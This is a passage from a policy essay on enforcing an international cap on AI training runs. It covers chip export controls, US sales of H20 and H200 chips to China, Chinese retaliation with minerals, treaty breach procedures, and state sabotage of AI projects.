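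### A fixed danger or a moving frontier

How much this matters depends on what members fear. In one view, they need to control only the most powerful models of the day, and small amounts of leaked computing power will never produce those. Aarne and Petrie, who propose security hardware for AI chips, roughly agree, because they consider the most powerful models the most likely source of serious international risk.

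Barnett assumes that a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe could still cause one however far ahead the leading developers are by then. Algorithmic progress, which he says could be between threefold and 60-fold a year, keeps lowering the number of chips needed to train such a model. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics chip would be enough, and he thinks controls on computing power would be infeasible by then.

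Both positions can be true at once. Suppose that a non-member can perform runs of 10^24 FLOP and never gets another chip. The leaders start at 10^26 and increase their runs fivefold each year, the recent trend according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Everyone's methods improve at g = 3, and a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. Measuring each run by the computation it would take today to get the same result gives:

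| Year | Non-member | Leaders | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100 times |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^28 | 2,500 times |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^30 | 62,500 times |
| 7 | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^34 | 7.8 million times |

The leaders' advantage grows every year, but the non-member still passes the danger level in the seventh year. Fivefold growth is unlikely to last that long, but slower growth would change only the leaders' column.

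The example also shows why the moving-frontier view fits a training-run agreement badly. The leaders stay ahead only if they keep training larger models, which a cap forbids. If members held their own runs to 10^24 FLOP, the non-member in the example would be level with them from the start. Aarne and Petrie mostly consider arrangements in which frontier development continues under rules, and their argument is much stronger there.

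For members that cap their own runs, much depends on whether a lead in AI capabilities would protect anyone. If the danger is cyberattacks, defenders with better models might find and repair weaknesses before a weaker attacker could exploit them. Scher and colleagues doubt that this works in general. They give biological weapons as a possible case where attack stays cheaper than defence, and expect that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defence eventually wins. The size of anyone's lead would not matter if even one superintelligence were uncontrolled.

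Small leaks can sometimes do harm even on the moving-frontier view. Aarne and Petrie note that someone who defeats the security on a few chips could break rules on fine-tuning, and that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Such a theft would matter more as the leaders' models become more capable.

No one knows where the danger level is, and Barnett thinks governments might recognise it only after passing it. In the example, a level of 10^25 FLOP would give members about two years before the non-member reached it, while a level of 10^30 would give them more than 12. If a research ban halved g to 1.5, both periods would become about 2.7 times as long. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. At g = 3, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion over 20 years, so a chip ban alone could not support such a halt unless the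 danger level were at first far beyond anything a non-member could reach.

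## Whether supplier states hold together, and how they can answer a breach

As training needs fewer chips, each chip a supplier sells to a non-member does more damage to the agreement. The seller keeps all the profit but shares the added danger with the other members.

### The seller's temptation

Suppose ten states have agreed not to sell AI chips to non-members. One of them could earn 10 units from a sale that adds 40 units of expected harm, spread evenly over the ten. The seller bears only 4 units of harm, so it gains 6, while the ten together lose 30. If all ten make such a sale, each earns 10 but bears 40, ending up 30 worse off than if nobody had sold.

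A state that expected to suffer more than a quarter of the harm would refuse the sale out of self-interest, which is one reason to want the largest powers as members. Scarcity of chips also weakens the incentive to sell to a non-member. If another buyer would pay 8 for the same chips, selling to the non-member earns only 2 extra, which is less than the seller's own share of the harm. A seller is most tempted when it believes somebody else will supply the buyer anyway, because refusing then gives up the profit without preventing the harm.

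AI chips were scarce in late 2026. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, a chip ban costs suppliers little during a shortage, but they would have more reason to abandon it in a slump.

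### American sales of the H20 and H200

No treaty obliges the United States to withhold chips from China, but its recent record shows how quickly a supplier can change its mind.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington restricts sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China |
| July 2025 | It promises to license them after all |
| August 2025 | It claims 15% of the revenue |
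| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, 6.7 times as fast by TPP |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 sales |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access; Nvidia stops its licensed shipments |

The administration reversed itself during trade talks and allowed H20 sales to resume. According to Financial Times reporting in Mediafax's *SUA*, officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the renewed sales were part of negotiations over rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Twenty security experts and former officials protested that the sales endangered the American lead in AI.

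Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, defended the sales with the familiar argument that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) contrasts his argument with the view of Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, that controls "buy us critical time".

The US government also had a financial reason to keep granting licences. Besides taking a 15% share of revenue, it put a 25% tariff on H200s that passed through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If the tariff applied to all of them, it raised about $600 million in three months, more than twice BIS's annual budget.

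China held back many of the chips that the United States had approved. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending China's permission to enter. China wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for 2026. China was evidently willing to give up a lot of computing power to avoid depending on American suppliers.

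Several Chinese internet companies had still received about 10,000 H200s each, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under four months. A single licensed sale to a non-member could therefore damage a training-run agreement as much as a large smuggling operation could.

### Divisions in Washington

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that his department and three others had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. He blamed the Commerce Department, saying it "has the pen," according to The Times of Israel's *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*. The New York Times had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales, though a person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it.

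BIS wrote the remote-access rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Bessent later played down the dispute, but it suggests that a supplier's compliance can depend on which department controls the licences. The Commerce Department promotes exports as well as restricting them, and in March 2026 it launched a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. An agreement could reduce this conflict by requiring each member to let its security officials block a licence.

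In early December, Congress was close to limiting the administration's discretion over export licenses. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Representative Brian Mast introduced it, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing certain chip exports to China and other rivals. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) compares this requirement to the existing review of major arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed the criticism that the bill would limit Trump's authority.

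Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This is a weak check, because a president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The act's other main provision is stronger. Eastland reported that it would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months.

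Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* describes how Nvidia and its competitor AMD had lobbied against the provisions. A year earlier, Nvidia had helped remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips, from the annual defence bill. An agreement would face similar lobbying in every supplier state. A statutory ban would make it harder for a president to give way, but, like the MATCH Act, it would limit what Washington could offer China.

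### Retaliation with minerals

China can retaliate against countries that refuse to sell it chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after Washington widened its chip controls. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors, and antimony has military uses. China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China also restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened those controls in October, which helped force Washington to back down in that year's trade war.

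After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce, China suspended the ban on the three minerals for a year from November 2025. It has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China had not abolished its export-control system. Exporters still need licences, and China still bans sales to the American military. Because the extension lasts only two months, Beijing can also threaten to reinstate the ban again soon.

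China has its own reasons for restraint. In November 2026 its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule, but extended the minerals suspension a week later. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the escalation of export controls and should hold off on reimposing its limits on rare earths.

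Even occasional retaliation could divide an allied agreement. In the ten-state example, a member gains 6 by selling. If it would also lose 5 to retaliation for refusing, selling leaves it 11 better off. China could pressure the member that most needs Chinese minerals and offer relief in return for chips.

Allies may also suffer from American decisions and get no relief when the United States reaches a truce with China. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reported that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had paused some shipments to China after the new American rules. It was unclear whether China would ease its rare-earth restrictions on Japan as it had for the United States.

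Members could prepare by holding shared stockpiles, compensating any member that China singled out, and financing mines and refineries outside China. In November, Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to diversify mineral supplies. Japan's experience suggests that diversifying can work, but slowly. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60% over a decade. Members of an allied agreement would need to make these preparations before its chip ban began.

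Under a US–China agreement, members could withhold the same minerals from a non-member that was building its own chip industry. China would then help enforce the chip ban, and the remaining non-members would have much less to threaten in return.

### Controls as a bargaining tool

Washington could offer to ease its current chip controls in return for limits on training. But the controls could also convince Beijing that any agreement on chips was meant to keep China behind.

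Some American officials already treat access to chips as negotiable. In November 2025 Bessent suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China once it had developed several better generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. Mast, who opposed even H200 sales, would keep such chips out of any deal. An agreement would need to offer China access in return for accepting the cap and inspections, and neither position includes that exchange.

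China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the enforcement of American law abroad. The ministry's spokesman accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese technology industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

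Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues more broadly that the United States is turning computing power into a reward for political and economic loyalty. Its main example is a draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026. According to leaked details, a foreign company seeking more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from its government and matching investment in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, also worried that Washington wanted the worldwide licence requirement as leverage over allies.

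Chatham House, a British think tank, criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as an asset to restrict or bargain with. It argues that Washington's policy reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. It wants the United States and its partners to agree on computation limits, controls on the use of finished models, and identity checks for cloud customers. These proposals are also aimed at American adversaries, so they would not address China's complaint by themselves.

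The H20 episode is a poor precedent for trading chips for a cap on training. It showed that Washington would negotiate, but over rare earths, which are unrelated to the danger of a training run. Beijing could reasonably expect a later president to demand something else. The H200s left in Hong Kong also suggest that China places less value on unreliable chip supplies than American negotiators might hope.

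An offer would be more believable if Washington published the conditions in advance, tied them only to verified compliance with the cap, and accepted the same cap. That would require a large change in policy. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A common cap would largely remove that lead.

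### Penalties on companies and transit states

If a company breaks the chip rules, members can fine it, prosecute its managers or stop supplying it. American law also covers companies that help afterwards. General Prohibition Ten bars a company that knows of a violation involving a controlled chip from further dealings with that chip, so a repair firm or data-centre landlord could be liable as well as the smuggler. If members copied this rule, a non-member's project would lose much of its lawful technical help, though a government could still use its own engineers.

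Members can also blacklist a transit company, as the United States did with Megaspeed. This stops law-abiding suppliers from selling to it, but its owners may start again under another name.

If a government keeps allowing diversion, members can restrict chip supply to the whole country. They could first require a licence for each shipment, as BIS now does for Malaysia and four other countries, and later refuse new orders. The threat works best on countries with large data-centre industries, which would usually lose more from a ban than they earn from smuggling. But hospitals and banks also rely on those data centres, which often belong to companies from member states. Members may hesitate to impose a total ban that would hurt their own companies.

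### When a government breaks the limit

The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It has a procedure for suspected breaches by members. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, a majority of the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Council can then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

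Although these deadlines are short for diplomacy, a member with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, before it had to acknowledge the complaint. The procedure can work only if inspectors at the site have already noticed preparations for the run or can cut the power at once.

A non-member has no duty to answer or to admit inspectors. Article XII of the same text lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as responses that should normally come before force. Sanctions could make a government regret a training run and discourage others from copying it, but they would rarely stop a run in progress because most take months to have an effect.

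A remote off-switch might stop a run within minutes, but a non-member could prevent this by keeping its chips disconnected from outside networks. Security blocks that need regular digital licences would work better here, if engineers can build them, because a disconnected chip would stop when its licence expired.

### Sabotage and force

Article XII would let members take "Protective Actions" when credible evidence shows that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or is about to begin. Members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chip clusters or destroy hardware with military force. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop when the danger ends. Members may not use them to take territory or change a government.

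A single member could act without a prior vote, but it would have to publish its reasons and targets as soon as security allowed, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a measured action as a provocation. This would allow a fast response but would let one government act on its own interpretation of secret intelligence.

The treaty's definitions make this riskier. Any unauthorised AI development above the training limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, so a 12-day run on a thousand H100s, perhaps for a commercial language model, could count as grounds for an attack. The requirement of proportionality should prevent most such attacks, but the treaty would be safer with a much higher threshold for force than for an inspection.

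The legal basis is also doubtful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far a state may act before an attack, and a training run is several steps removed from one. A treaty cannot take away the Charter rights of a state that never joined it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Iraq then moved its weapons work into a larger secret programme.

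Scher and colleagues describe force only in general terms. They begin with export controls, followed by diplomacy and economic sanctions, and say that countries could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival powers will use such means even without a treaty. If one state alone built superintelligence, it could dominate the others or lose control of the system, so the others would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and hesitate to start. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

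They describe an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often. Next it could openly launch cyberattacks on the project's power supply or cooling, and only after that bomb the data centre, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They think building underground would take three to five times as long as normal and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To prevent a wider war, they propose that governments explain the ladder to each other, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

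The argument for sabotage depends on finding the project in time. A data centre used in a race to build superintelligence is large and hard to hide, and spies could also break into its employees' phones. A thousand H100s in an ordinary building are much harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might conceal 10,000 or more. Sabotage is therefore a more plausible way to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP than one of 10^24.

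Secret sabotage could also make escalation harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. But a government that feared attack could mistake ordinary faults, like those that kept interrupting Meta's training run, for sabotage and retaliate. An attack that nobody recognised would not deter anyone, but if the attacker revealed itself to make the threat clear, the other government would face pressure to respond.

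The danger of enforcing the cap by force would depend heavily on whether China had joined the agreement. Under an allied agreement without China, enforcement could mean attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed state, so members would probably tolerate a breach instead. Under a US–China agreement, the two powers could threaten most non-members with little fear of retaliation. Their threats would be more believable, but they would also be more likely to misuse them.

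### How much time members would have

Export controls help with all of these responses by limiting how many chips a non-member can use, which lengthens a run. If members need a certain number of days to stop a run after it starts, the largest cluster they can tolerate is

chips = H100-days needed for the run / days needed to respond

| Time members need to respond | Most H100s under a cap of 10^24 FLOP | Most H100s under a cap of 10^26 FLOP |
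|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,660 | 166,000 |
| 30 days | 390 | 38,700 |
| 180 days | 64 | 6,400 |
| 2 years | 16 | 1,600 |

The table assumes that members notice the run on its first day. If they discover a 12-day run on its tenth day, they have two days left, and even a prepared cyberattack may come too late. Once the run ends, the government can copy the model to a portable drive, so bombing the data centre would no longer destroy it.

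Warning before the run starts is much more useful, especially under a strict cap. If members learned of a 12-day run 90 days before it began, they would have 102 days to stop it, more than eight times as long as if they learned when it began. For a 10^26 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s, the same warning would increase the time from 116 days to 206.

Controls can give member states some warning of a breach because they force buyers to collect chips slowly. A government buying from ten dealers who can each supply 30 chips a month would need more than three months to collect a thousand, and any of the dealers could inform on it. In an open market, it could order the same chips from one supplier in an afternoon without raising suspicion. But members gain this time only if they share what they learn and have agreed beforehand what evidence will trigger each response.

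Export controls would barely delay a member that already has a large stock of chips. If it expelled inspectors from data centres holding 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting existing chips remain makes such a breakout easier. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if members instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to let chips remain to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on inspections and the political will to act quickly.
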